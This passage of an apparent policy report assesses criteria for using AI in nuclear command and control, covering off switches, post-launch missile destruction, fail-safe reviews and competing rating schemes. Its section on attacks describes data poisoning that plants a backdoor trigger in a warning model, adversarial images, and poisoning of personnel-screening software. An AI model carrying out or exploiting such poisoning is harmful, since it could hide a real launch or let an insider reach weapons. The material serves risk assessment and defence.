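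The January memorandum also creates a practical problem, because it calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. The memorandum doesn't mention nuclear command and control, so it is unclear how far the deadline applies there. If a warning centre did adopt each new model, it would have to repeat its drills every time, since the model could fail in ways that officers had not learned to recognise.

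### Always and never

Most machines are safe when stopped. Engineers can design a train to brake when its controls fail, for example, because a stationary train is usually safer than one out of control. Nuclear forces have no equivalent safe state under the always/never rule, because an off switch that makes an unauthorised launch less likely could also stop an authorised one.

If an AI guards the network that carries launch orders and blocks messages that look like a cyberattack, its designers have to decide whether the network should still carry messages when someone switches the AI off. If it stops carrying them, switching off the AI disables the deterrent, and an enemy who could do that would not need to destroy any missiles. Letting messages through removes one barrier to a forged order, but it is probably the better choice, provided that the existing authentication codes and human checks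 work without the AI. If the AI has replaced those codes and checks, neither choice is acceptable.

The American system handles the conflict partly by working differently before and after a launch order. The US Air Force requires safeguards in nuclear software that make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association. It also runs studies in which people look for ways to cause an unauthorised launch. But according to Global Zero, once the president has ordered a preplanned strike, the command system is built to "speedily enable, not block" it. Switching off an AI tool could therefore be a sensible precaution in peacetime but seriously obstruct a strike minutes after the president orders it.

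An enemy might also get operators to switch the system off themselves. If the enemy fed a warning tool strange data, officers might reasonably conclude that the tool had failed and disconnect it just before an attack. Lindsay, a political scientist who studies cyber operations, says that covertly taking control of nuclear command networks from a distance is extremely difficult, and that attempts to do so could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. The attacker in this example would need less access, because corrupting one input might be enough.

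Turning a system back on can also be dangerous. The US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by NTI, concluded that keeping fewer missiles on alert could give an adversary an incentive to attack before the forces had returned to alert. An AI warning tool that took an hour to restart could create the same incentive if a state depended on it. The state would be safer if its officers could assess attacks competently during that hour, so separability in this case also protects the deterrent.

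### Destroying a missile after launch

Lin illustrates damage limitation with an AI that accidentally launches an intercontinental ballistic missile. He says such a system would be less risky if people could disable the missile by means independent of the AI, though he doesn't suggest giving AI the power to launch one.

A safety officer can destroy a test missile after launch by remote control. When the physicist Sherman Frankel wrote *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the United States had no way to destroy or divert a deployed nuclear-armed missile launched by mistake, and there is no public sign that it has added one since. Permissive action links, locks that require a code before a warhead will arm, don't fill this gap, because crews unlock them before launch. In the 1984 Minuteman incident, the truck on the silo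 lid was independent of the faulty computer, but it could have prevented a launch only while the missile was still in the silo.

Frankel searched military and contractors' archives and found no official study of how to disarm or destroy a missile already in flight. This surprised him, because the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971. It required a state whose weapon was involved in an accident to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" it before it caused damage.

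He proposed a system that would work in five steps:

1. Sensors near the silos, radars or satellites detect a launch.
2. The information goes to a control centre.
3. Someone with authority over launches decides whether to abort.
4. A satellite relays a coded destruct signal to the missile.
5. The launching state tells the target state what has happened, and where the missile is.

The decision to destroy a launched missile would probably take longer than the few minutes that its engines burn, so most missiles would have to be destroyed in space. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the target state couldn't see that it had worked and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would show on radar, but a state could fake one. Frankel therefore also considered a very small nuclear explosion far above the earth, which satellites could detect by its X-rays. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter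 in a high orbit could deliver the signal, and expected most of the cost to come from the satellites and from modifying the parts that carry the warheads.

Military leaders had resisted adding a way to disable nuclear missiles in flight because an enemy might use it. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says that Strategic Air Command refused to put the test missiles' destruct mechanism on operational ones for fear that the Soviets would find a way to detonate them all in flight. It also quotes General Power's warning that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they worried mainly that such a mechanism would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable.

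Frankel proposed putting a random code inside each missile to keep an enemy from triggering its destruct mechanism. A 32-digit binary code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about 1 chance in 43 million of finding it. To protect the codes from spies, the state could change them regularly and split them between several centres. Once it had irrevocably decided to launch, it could send a second code that permanently turned off the destruct mechanism.

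That deals well with guessing and fairly well with stolen codes. It does less to address an enemy who tampers with the receivers before they are installed, which would bypass the codes. Frankel would not send the second code after a launch on warning, because one advantage of his system is that it would give leaders about 20 minutes to discover that the warning was false. During that time, the missiles would remain vulnerable to anyone who had stolen the codes.

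The extra 20 minutes could also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel thought it unrealistic that a president would gamble on being able to abort, given the caution of the previous 40 years. But an adversary that saw hundreds of missiles coming would have little reason to wait to see whether the president destroyed them. The system seems most useful for a single accidental launch, where the target state has more reason to believe an explanation.

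Early-warning satellites could supply the data for the destruct decision, but the safeguard would not be independent if those data passed through the same AI that had caused the launch. The control centre would therefore need its own sensors, such as those near the silos, and people who could abort a launch without confirmation from the AI.

### Fail-safe reviews that include AI

In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She argues that AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely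 as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She wants the reviews to cover AI used in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting as well as in command and control.

The US Congress required such a review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. They could not have considered the effects of the January 2026 memorandum. If models change every month, a review every few years can't examine each one, so reviewers would need to look at how the organisation approves changes and whether it retests the off switch afterwards.

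NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a state can start a review without negotiating with its rivals, so Lin's objection that nobody could verify an agreement on AI doesn't apply. The European Leadership Network and its Asia-Pacific counterpart have encouraged reviews by holding workshops with non-governmental partners in China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. However, other states can't tell whether a secret review was thorough or whether anyone acted on it.

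Peter Hayes (2026), writing for the Nautilus Institute, summarises a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning that includes steps for avoiding and managing errors. He suggests that nuclear-armed states share such procedures as a minimum starting point. States could explain how they confirm a warning or notify each other of an accident without revealing much about their software. They would have to be more careful about describing when operators disconnect an AI tool, since an attacker could use that information to make operators disconnect it.

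## Combining the criteria into a rating

There is no agreed way to combine an assessor's answers on the six criteria into a single rating. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists (2025) workshop knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to bring more AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

Lin's rule in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is to note which criteria an application meets and consider it more sensible the more criteria it meets. The criteria have no common measure. For example, ten more minutes for review and a working off switch both reduce risk, but nobody can say how much extra review time would reduce risk as much as the off switch does.

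### Lin's own trial of the rule

In a set of lecture slides, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) combined criteria into a total for each of the five functions of nuclear command and control. He called the result a "strawman", a rough version for others to criticise.

| Function | Low stakes | Civilian counterpart | Time for review | Ground truth | Separability | Damage limitation | Total |
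|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | 5 |
| Situation monitoring | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Depends | Depends | About 4 |
| Force direction | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Decision-making | No | "Yes, but" | No | No | No | No | 1 |

Lin seems to have counted each "sometimes" as about half a yes. The slides give no reasons for individual marks, and two of them are surprising. Planning counts as low-stakes, although it includes choosing nuclear targets. Situation monitoring gets a yes for review time, although it includes missile warning, where officers have minutes. Lin may have had slower work in mind, such as watching an adversary build new silos. A whole function is probably too broad to rate, because a single mark then covers both safe and dangerous applications.

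### Six applications rated

The next table rates single applications with a yes or no for each criterion. Lin's own examples support the six marks labeled "Lin". The other 30 are not his, and he might dispute some of them. An application gets a yes for damage limitation only if the safeguard still works after someone has accepted the AI's output. Otherwise, it would get two yeses for having one careful reviewer.

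| Application | Low stakes | Civilian counterpart | Time for review | Ground truth | Separability | Damage limitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance of silo ventilation fans | Yes (Lin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Cruise-missile flight planning before a conflict | No | Yes (Lin) | Yes | Yes (Lin) | Yes | No | 4 |
| Continuous screening of personnel | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
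| Pre-planned target selection | No | No | Yes (Lin) | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Fusion of warning sensors | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Real-time recommendation of courses of action | No (Lin) | No | No | No (Lin) | No | No | 0 |

A wrong forecast about a fan wastes a spare part or leads to a repair. Airlines make similar forecasts, crews have weeks to question a forecast, and inspections show whether it was right. Without the software, crews could go back to replacing fans on a fixed schedule, and a temperature alarm would reveal any fan that failed unexpectedly.

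Flight planning fails the stakes criterion because a bad route could lose a nuclear-armed missile or take it over a third country. Lin gives route optimisation as an example of a task with a commercial counterpart, and says people can measure the results of optimisation objectively. Planners have time to check the route and could calculate one with older software. Flight planning also fails the damage limitation criterion because there is no public sign that crews could recall or destroy the missile in flight.

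The yes for ground truth assumes that planners chose the right thing to measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes a planner who tells an AI to maximise the probability of destroying one target. The resulting plan would score perfectly on that measure, but it throws up dust and fallout that spoil other nuclear missions nearby.

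An error in target selection could put a warhead on a place no leader meant to hit, and nobody can undo a detonation. No company does comparable work. Planners have time to review a target list drawn up in advance, as Lin says, and they chose targets without AI for decades. They can confirm that a building is a command post, but they have no record of whether destroying it would end or widen a war.

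The marks for sensor fusion assume a US warning centre that has kept its direct sensor feeds and practises working without the tool. Stakes and review time get a no because the president may launch the silo missiles before the incoming warheads land. Driverless cars also combine sensor data but are too different to count as a counterpart, and there is no record of a real nuclear attack to test the tool against. If the tool raised a false alarm, other headquarters with their own feeds could still stop it, as they did in 1979. A centre that gave up the direct feeds would lose both yes marks and score zero.

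An AI recommendation for a course of action in a crisis fails on stakes and ground truth by Lin's account, and "real-time" use leaves no time for a proper review. Lin's slides list decision-making as "Yes, but" for having a civilian counterpart. A strict rater would say no, because chatbots that advise the public do a different job. It also fails on separability because, as McDonnell and colleagues warn, staff who rely on AI for analysis and options may lose the skill to produce their own. A commander who acts on the recommendation can recall bombers but cannot undo a strike.

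Even an accurate answer can mislead someone who has no time to question it. In another of McDonnell and colleagues' examples, a leader asks an AI whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The AI interprets "likely" as a probability above 50% and answers yes, but the leader understands it to mean much closer to certainty.

### AI for screening people and controlling access

Lin's fifth principle is that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in the right setting. As an example, he proposes using AI to screen personnel who have access to the weapons.

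Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015), only people who demonstrate reliability may perform specified nuclear duties. They remain under continuous evaluation, which means considering each new piece of information as it arrives instead of reviewing everyone at intervals. Lin lists money troubles, drug misuse, crime, mental disorders and security violations among the grounds for disqualification. Lin would use AI to sift the incoming information because there is so much of it.

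The US government already does something similar for ordinary security clearances. Defense One (2025) reported that about four million clearance holders were enrolled in continuous vetting, which reviews their actions automatically. An official at the vetting agency says the agency is trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the matter to a human (Defense One, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026).

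Those humans have a growing workload. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* reports that the agency had 98,000 open investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. It attributes the growth to an influx of continuous-vetting alerts that investigators had to resolve. So screening can meet the criterion of time for review in each case even though the organisation has too few reviewers. The programme for nuclear personnel is separate, and its managers could avoid this shortage by hiring reviewers before they install the software.

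Human review can also clear someone whom the software wrongly flagged, but it cannot catch someone whom the software wrongly passed over, because the reviewer never sees that person. That person would keep access to nuclear weapons, so the stakes are not low. Screening gets a yes for damage limitation because other safeguards, such as locks on the weapons and rules that require two people to be present, do not depend on the software. It is separable as long as supervisors keep reporting their own concerns. It has a civilian counterpart because companies monitor their staff for fraud in much the same way. It gets a no for ground truth because moving a flagged person to other work leaves the prediction untested.

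Lin also proposes recognising authorised staff at the door by their walk or another physical pattern, which he thinks suits AI because it is pattern recognition. McDonnell and colleagues list biometric access points and insider-threat monitoring among the uses that could reduce nuclear risk, but add that if guards come to trust such a system and it fails, it could let unauthorised people reach the weapons. The system could also fail by shutting out the proper crew during a crisis, which would break the "always" half of the always/never rule.

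### Ranking without weights

Some applications can be ranked without judging which criteria matter most. If one application meets every criterion that another meets, and at least one more, it ranks as safer. For example, flight planning ranks as safer than target selection because it meets the same two criteria, review time and separability, and also has a civilian counterpart and ground truth.

This rule can't order most possible pairs of profiles. Six yes/no answers can form 2⁶ = 64 profiles, which make 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 pairs. The rule applies to a pair only if, for each criterion, both applications meet it, neither does, or only the safer one does. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. In 64 of them the two profiles are identical, so the rule can order the remaining 665 pairs, or 33% of the 2,016.

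Counting the yes marks orders another 921 pairs and leaves 430 tied. But it gives every criterion equal weight, which is hard to defend if the criteria have no common measure.

The rule does much better on the six applications, ordering 12 of the 15 pairs without counting. Applications for use in an emergency tend to fail several criteria together, so the marks already fall into a rough order. In Lin's own table, the rule orders seven of the ten pairs of functions.

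It leaves three pairs of applications unsettled. Flight planning has ground truth where personnel screening has damage limitation, and counting ties them at four. Target selection and sensor fusion tie at two. Counting puts flight planning ahead of sensor fusion, four to two, even though only sensor fusion has damage limitation. Few people would need a table to see that a fan forecast is safer than a strike recommendation, but an assessor would want help with these closer comparisons.

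### A vault door and a film list

Counting can also give an absurd answer. Suppose a biometric system controls the door of a nuclear weapons store. The stakes are catastrophic, but the system meets the other five criteria. Companies use similar locks, a guard has time to question anyone at the door, and testers can try it on people whose identities they know. The guards can switch it off and check passes by hand, and an intruder would still have to get past the locks on the weapons.

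Suppose another AI recommends films to off-duty crews on the same base. The stakes are trivial, streaming companies do the same thing, and viewers have all evening to reconsider. But there is no correct answer to which film is best, the film library is unusable without the recommender, and no independent monitor checks for bad choices. The recommender meets three criteria.

The count rates the vault door as safer than the film list, by five to three. The door may well be safe enough to use, but it is clearly not the safer of the two, because an error could give a stranger access to a nuclear weapon. In the count, a civilian counterpart or an off switch can cancel out that danger.

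### Vetoes

An assessor could refuse any application that combines catastrophic stakes with no damage limitation, whatever its total score. The assessor would need to define "catastrophic", for example as stakes where an error could lead to a nuclear launch or detonation that no leader intended, including a detonation in the wrong place. Under that definition, the veto would exclude real-time courses of action and pre-planned target selection. Sensor fusion would pass only while the direct feeds remained available. Flight planning is a borderline case, because a bad route would be more likely to lose a missile than to destroy the wrong city.

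Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, similarly wants states to keep AI-assisted software entirely out of both the selection of nuclear war-plan targets and adaptive targeting. Under such a veto, the review time that Lin values in pre-planned targeting would not improve the rating, even if planners spent a year examining the list.

The veto also gives a contractor whose project depends on a yes for damage limitation a strong reason to describe a weak safeguard as a good one. And it can never exclude an application like the vault door, which fails only on stakes and so must meet the other five criteria, including damage limitation.

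Lin's slides also come close to setting a veto. He writes that a narrow set of applications "should be avoided at all costs", and that for others nobody yet knows enough to judge. But he says the checklist "starts a discussion; it does not end it", and he does not say which marks would put an application in either group.

### Grades and weights

Grades would be more accurate than yes-or-no marks. Reviewers may have a year to check a target list and only a week to check a personnel flag, yet both are marked "yes." Lin's ratings already include "usually" and "sometimes." "Depends" is less useful as a grade, because it mostly means that the assessor has to find out how the system is built.

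Grades make it harder to rank applications without weights, though. With three grades for each criterion, there are 729 possible profiles, and one profile is at least as good as the other on every criterion in only 17% of pairs, about half the share for yes/no marks. An assessor who adds up the grades has to decide what a "sometimes" is worth. Lin apparently chose a half but gives no reason.

Weighting the criteria would directly address the problem with the vault door. If low stakes counted for four points and every other criterion for one, the film list would score six and the door five. Any weight above three for low stakes would put the film list ahead. But the scores of the five high-stakes applications in the table would not change, because none of them earns the extra points.

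Other weights would change their order. If damage limitation counted double, screening would outscore flight planning by five to four, and sensor fusion would outscore target selection by three to two. If time for review and ground truth counted double instead, the order within both pairs would reverse. No accident record shows which weights are right, and a programme manager could choose whichever set favoured the project. Lin observes that AI is more likely to be introduced at programme level, although policymakers should manage much of its introduction.

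A veto with a written reason for each mark seems the least bad of these repairs. Outsiders can challenge the few judgements it relies on, whereas a weighted total hides many small judgements in one number. If two applications pass the veto but still can't be ranked, it is better for an assessor to say so than to rank them by the count.

### Criteria that overlap

Adding up the marks also makes sense only if each one contributes something separate. Time for review and ground truth depend on each other, so target selection's mark for review time is worth less than it appears. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop avoided this problem by treating the two as one condition. They were less concerned about outputs that people can both validate and use without time pressure.

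Other criteria can count the same fact twice. Both marks for sensor fusion depend largely on the direct feeds, which let officers work without the tool and let other headquarters catch its mistakes. The marks for a civilian counterpart and ground truth may also rest on the same test results. Two yes marks based on the same fact are weaker support than two based on separate facts, so the written reasons should include the basis for each mark.

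### Risk without benefit

The six criteria measure an application's risks but not its benefits. A spell-checker, for example, would meet all six but do almost nothing for nuclear safety. Lin lists benefits on a separate slide, without scores. He thinks integrating large volumes of varied information could transform force management and situation monitoring, but he expects only marginal gains from shortening the time between a launch order and the launch. McDonnell and colleagues would probably rate that benefit higher, because they think faster transmission of orders could give a president more time to decide.

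The European Leadership Network notes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) that many risks and benefits are "heavily interconnected", because the same technical features affect both. Speed, for example, makes a warning tool attractive but also tempts people to act before they have checked its output.

An application can also increase risk by working well, and none of the six criteria covers this. Predictive maintenance has the top score in the table, but McDonnell and colleagues list it among the uses whose effect on nuclear risk is uncertain. It would keep more weapons available, and they can't say whether that would make a leader more or less likely to escalate. Hruby and Miller describe a sensor system that tracks hypersonic missiles, which existing radars detect late. Americans would see the system as a source of extra warning time,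 but to Russians it would look like a step towards shooting down their missiles.

The benefits are most disputed for the application that scored zero. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes that a commander have an AI calculate which strike option is most likely to end a conflict and which is most likely to provoke a full nuclear response. The commander would treat the answer as one input among several. McDonnell and colleagues suggest training such tools to avoid escalation. They cite the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when, by their account, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war.

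Hruby and Miller doubt that generating options requires AI, since ordinary programs can already calculate blast and radiation for a given target and the day's weather. They still count decision support among the uses with manageable risks, while Lin's slides give decision-making one mark out of six. Hruby and Miller would accept some risk for better information in a crisis, but Lin's list has no column for the possible value of that information.

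## Other rating schemes and what they add

Lin designed his criteria for operational risk, which comes from a state's use of AI in its own forces. His slides also list other research themes on AI and nuclear weapons, which his talk does not cover. These include an adversary's use of AI, for example to interfere with the command system, feed disinformation to decision-makers or make the state's nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack. Other researchers have written schemes that cover some of these dangers. Governments also have rules, but most deal with weapons or software in general.

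The fusion tool for warning sensors is a good case for comparing the rating schemes. It met two of the six criteria only because the hypothetical US warning centre had kept its direct sensor feeds.

### Benefit and stability

Hruby and Miller chart five uses of AI by benefit and risk, without numbers. They colour each use to show its effect on strategic stability, which is greatest when neither side has a reason to strike first. They rate reliable communication best on all three measures, and automated retaliation as the riskiest and most destabilising use. Fully autonomous nuclear weapons also rate badly, while early warning and decision support fall in between.

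This differs from Lin's slides, where force direction, the function that includes sending a launch order, got only two marks out of six. The ratings differ partly because Hruby and Miller rate something narrower, software that detects cyberattacks or finds the best route for a message. They also count an effect that Lin leaves out. If a damaged network could quickly reroute its messages, leaders would have less reason to escalate after an attack on it.

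They rate sensor fusion differently depending on the sensors. They think AI that combines data from existing satellites and radars would probably be stabilising if its operators managed the risks, because it might give leaders a fuller picture and more time. But a system that also used new sensors to spot mobile missiles preparing to launch "could be seriously destabilizing". A state with a small arsenal might respond by adopting launch on warning or building more missiles. Two fusion tools with the same error rate and the same reviewers could therefore get opposite ratings because only one of them can find the other side's weapons.

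### The kind of model

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, treats hand-written rules and machine learning as very different risks, whereas Hruby and Miller consider them together. Her report for the European Leadership Network drew on workshops with experts from the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. She is more worried about deep learning, which passes data through many layers of artificial neurons and is the basis of today's chatbots. She proposes giving models scores to identify the high-risk ones, and wants the five states to agree to a moratorium on adding those to their nuclear command systems.

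Saltini's 2025 brief for the European Leadership Network lists three things to assess:

- the model's technical properties, such as its reliability and its vulnerability to attack;
- the job it does, whether inside the nuclear command system or next to it;
- the amount of human control and the backup systems available.

She also holds that a failure of the AI should never have catastrophic consequences, whatever the application's other merits. This resembles a veto on applications without damage limitation.

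By that standard, an opaque image-recognition model would be a high risk in early warning if it had no backup or an enemy could easily hack it. Saltini thinks the same system could be beneficial if developers had largely dealt with false output and cyberattack, and the warning centre used it alongside something else. A rule-based fusion tool and a deep-learning one would get the same marks under Lin's criteria if everything around them were the same, but Saltini's framework would distinguish between them.

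It wouldn't always favour the simpler tool, though. Rule-based software does badly in situations its rules don't cover. A complex model can handle more of them, but Saltini says no current technique makes such a model transparent without reducing its performance. An assessor might have to choose between a tool that officers can check and one that is more often right.

The word "never" is also hard to apply, because no test can show that a fusion tool has no chance of contributing to a mistaken launch. Saltini and Yanliang Pan have proposed a numerical threshold for that probability.

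### Questions and experiments

In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, from the same think tank, Bianco and Paul (2024) argue that studying one technology at a time misses the risks that come from several acting together. Their framework covers AI, drones and other autonomous systems, anti-satellite capabilities, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies, but it gives no rating.

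They class the risks as technological, operational or strategic, and note that one kind can lead to another. For example, a fusion tool might report a missile that doesn't exist, which would be a technological failure. If an officer believed it because the tool had usually been right, that would be an operational failure. The opponent might then see forces going on alert and conclude that an attack was coming, which would be a strategic failure.

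The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) describes a method in which a state works through a checklist of open-ended questions, then chooses from a list of guardrails that includes training, best practices for operators and unilateral pledges. This suits secretive organisations because they can keep their answers private. However, a defence ministry could complete the checklist without changing anything.

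The framework is most useful for assessing combinations of events. Suppose a warning satellite goes silent on the same day that a convincing fake video shows an enemy president ordering an attack. Officers could probably deal with either event alone, but the video makes a technical fault look like the start of a war. An assessor who rated only the fusion tool would probably miss this combination.

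Bianco and Paul leave out hypersonic missiles, partly because some ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speeds. Hruby and Miller treat hypersonic missiles as a major reason to build new sensors and use AI to interpret the data. Two careful assessors could rate the same fusion tool differently just because they disagree about which weapons it needs to detect.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes experiments. Testers would measure how often a model gives false output in a wide range of realistic conditions, observe how officers use it, and simulate attacks to see how both the model and the officers respond. A nuclear application needs tests on the kind of data it would receive, some of which is secret, so public tests of false output would not be enough.

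Lin's ground truth criterion only considers whether right answers exist, whereas the memo would have someone do the scoring. But the memo doesn't say what error rate would be too high. Strategic Command would help write and apply the framework, even though it would use many of the resulting tools and might want them approved. The Pentagon's AI office would share the work of applying the framework, which should provide some independence.

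| Scheme | Verdict on sensor fusion | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lin's six criteria | Meets two | Losing the direct feeds, which would leave none |
| Hruby and Miller | Probably stabilising with existing sensors, if operators manage the risks | Sensors that can also find mobile missiles |
| Saltini | Possibly beneficial with a secure, reliable model and a backup | An opaque model with no backup |
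| Bianco and Paul | No verdict, only risks to consider | Not applicable |
| Federation of American Scientists | No verdict before testing | The test results |

Hruby and Miller are the most favourable, but they attach serious conditions. They warn that training data are sparse, and that a person might not notice the tool's error or work out an independent answer in time. In 2021, they thought that AI was not yet understandable enough and that adequate methods for testing it did not yet exist.

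### Attacks on the AI itself

Most tests of a model rely on cases that nobody designed to fool it, but an enemy can choose the cases. A model that misreads one in a million test images might misread a particular altered image every time, and an enemy would send that image.

One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Suppose an enemy inserts false records into the training data of a fusion tool. The records show missile launches with a faint flicker in the infrared signal, but they are labeled "no launch". The model learns to treat the flicker as a sign that there is no launch. It passes its tests, because ordinary test launches don't flicker. During a real attack, the enemy adds the flicker to the satellite's data stream and the tool raises no alert. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls this kind of hidden weakness a backdoor.

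An attacker can also deceive a model without tampering with its training. Hruby and Miller describe changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but chosen to make the software misclassify it. An enemy could use such methods to hide a launch. Hruby and Miller add that a third country could send false signals of an incoming attack as a diversion.

Deliberate attacks weaken the case for relying on two sensors. The earlier calculation, in which a double alarm was real 99% of the time, assumed that the sensors failed by chance and independently. An enemy with access to both data streams, or to the one model that combines them, could cause two false alarms at once.

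A system can score well on the six criteria and still be vulnerable to data poisoning. Personnel screening met four of them, including the ones on civilian counterparts and damage limitation. But an enemy who wanted to get one agent near nuclear weapons could poison the screening software's data so that an unusual pattern of payments looked harmless. The software would work as well as before for everyone else, so its overall accuracy would hardly change.

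Hruby and Miller want developers to test models rigorously against poisoning and deceptive inputs before using them, and to keep checking afterwards. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that making models robust against such attacks has historically been very hard.

Keeping AI out of a command system would not remove the danger of a cyberattack. Hruby and Miller think a modernised digital command system may need AI to detect intruders quickly, even though that AI gives intruders something new to attack. An assessor should compare the network's security with and without AI.

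### Errors that spread

An error in one part of a nuclear command system can reach many others. The American system has more than 200 components, which form more than 19,900 possible pairs. Most pairs probably exchange no data, but testing each component separately doesn't check any of the connections.

Some of the connections lead outside the nuclear system. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nuclear command and the planned network for conventional forces would have to inform each other. Hruby and Miller conclude that nuclear command will probably exchange data with a system that uses AI, even if it uses no AI itself. Saltini gives the same warning about intelligence systems in a brief for the European Leadership Network.

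Suppose an intelligence tool and a fusion tool both work well most of the time. An error could still grow as follows:

1. The intelligence tool misreads a satellite image and reports that enemy missile launchers have left their base.
2. The fusion tool uses that report when it assesses an unclear infrared signal, and rates a launch as more likely.
3. A commander sees the rating and puts bombers on alert.
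4. The enemy notices the bombers and moves its launchers out of their base.
5. The intelligence tool reports the movement, this time correctly.

The commander now has two reports of the same movement, and the latest satellite image supports them. The original mistake has become very hard to find, because the enemy has now made the movement that was wrongly reported. Separability would help only up to a point, because even if the commander switched off both tools after putting the bombers on alert, the enemy would still have seen the bombers.

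Designers could attach a record of origin to every report, so that the fusion tool doesn't treat two copies of one report as independent evidence. This wouldn't help in this example, because the second report comes from a new image. Testers could find such a loop only in an exercise that includes the intelligence tool, the warning centre, the commander and someone playing the enemy. General Cotton called in 2024 for research into the cascading effects of AI models, according to Saltini's brief for the European Leadership Network.

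### The other side's fears

AI can also increase the risk of nuclear war without making a mistake. In one scenario in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an adversary that can use AI to find a state's missile submarines is more tempted to strike first and destroy them. The danger would grow as the AI improved.

One of Lin's examples, an AI that attacks satellites, has no connection to nuclear command. Lin includes it because he thinks nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to be the first step in a conflict. An assessor who looked only at AI inside the nuclear system would not rate it.

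In the submarine case, the six criteria largely miss the problem. Suppose a navy uses AI to search months of underwater recordings for the sound of foreign submarines. Marine biologists use similar software to find whales. Analysts have plenty of time to review the results, and the navy can test the software on its own submarines, whose positions it knows. The analysts can also work without the software, and a patrol sent to follow up a false detection would find nothing. The software would meet five of the six criteria and fail only on stakes. Yet greater accuracy would give an adversary more reason to fear for its submarines.

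Hruby and Miller cite two RAND researchers, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who argue that a system for tracking enemy missiles can be destabilising if others believe it is capable, even if it isn't. Hruby and Miller also describe how the proposed American sensors for tracking hypersonic missiles could start an arms race in which each government could sincerely describe its own steps as defensive. In their scenario, Russia fears for its missiles and relies more on a nuclear torpedo. The United States then considers underwater sensors, which might also find Russian submarines.

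When rating how an application affects rivals, an assessor could ask only whether it would give a rival a reason to act sooner in a crisis. A fear that makes an enemy launch earlier also endangers the state that caused it. There are reasonable objections to counting other fears, since rivals can say that almost any military improvement frightens them, and a state may want its enemies to worry about its abilities. Submarine tracking would give a rival a reason to act sooner, but software that keeps communications working after an attack probably would not, and Hruby and Miller expect such software to slow escalation.

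### Government rules

The best-known American rule on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers hardly any of the applications in this field. The Defense Department reissued it in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, so it excludes a fusion tool, although the tool's output could lead to a nuclear launch. It would probably cover Lin's satellite attacker.

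The military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, is more useful. Engineers list the ways in which a system could cause harm, then rate each for severity and probability. The standard acknowledges that the probability of a software failure is very difficult to determine. For software, engineers therefore combine severity with the degree of control the software has:

| Degree of control | What it means |
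|---|---|
| Autonomous | The software controls dangerous equipment and nobody can step in in time |
| Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to act, or the software displays information that an operator must act on at once |
| Redundant and fault-tolerant | The software gives commands or critical information, but several independent safeguards exist |
| Influential | The software informs an operator, who does not have to act on it to prevent an accident |
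| No safety impact | The software has no effect on safety |

A fusion tool in a warning centre with direct sensor feeds would probably count as redundant and fault-tolerant. Without those feeds, in a state that relied on launch on warning, it would look more like semi-autonomous software, even if a president made the decision. For a catastrophic hazard, that classification would raise the required checks to the highest level, which requires engineers to analyse the code as well as the requirements, architecture and design. This scale describes the human role more precisely than a yes-or-no rating of separability.

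The standard has two weaknesses for nuclear work. Its catastrophic category starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so an accident that kills one person gets the same severity rating as a nuclear war. Its highest level of checking suits hand-written software better than machine learning, because reading the code reveals little about how a learned model will behave.

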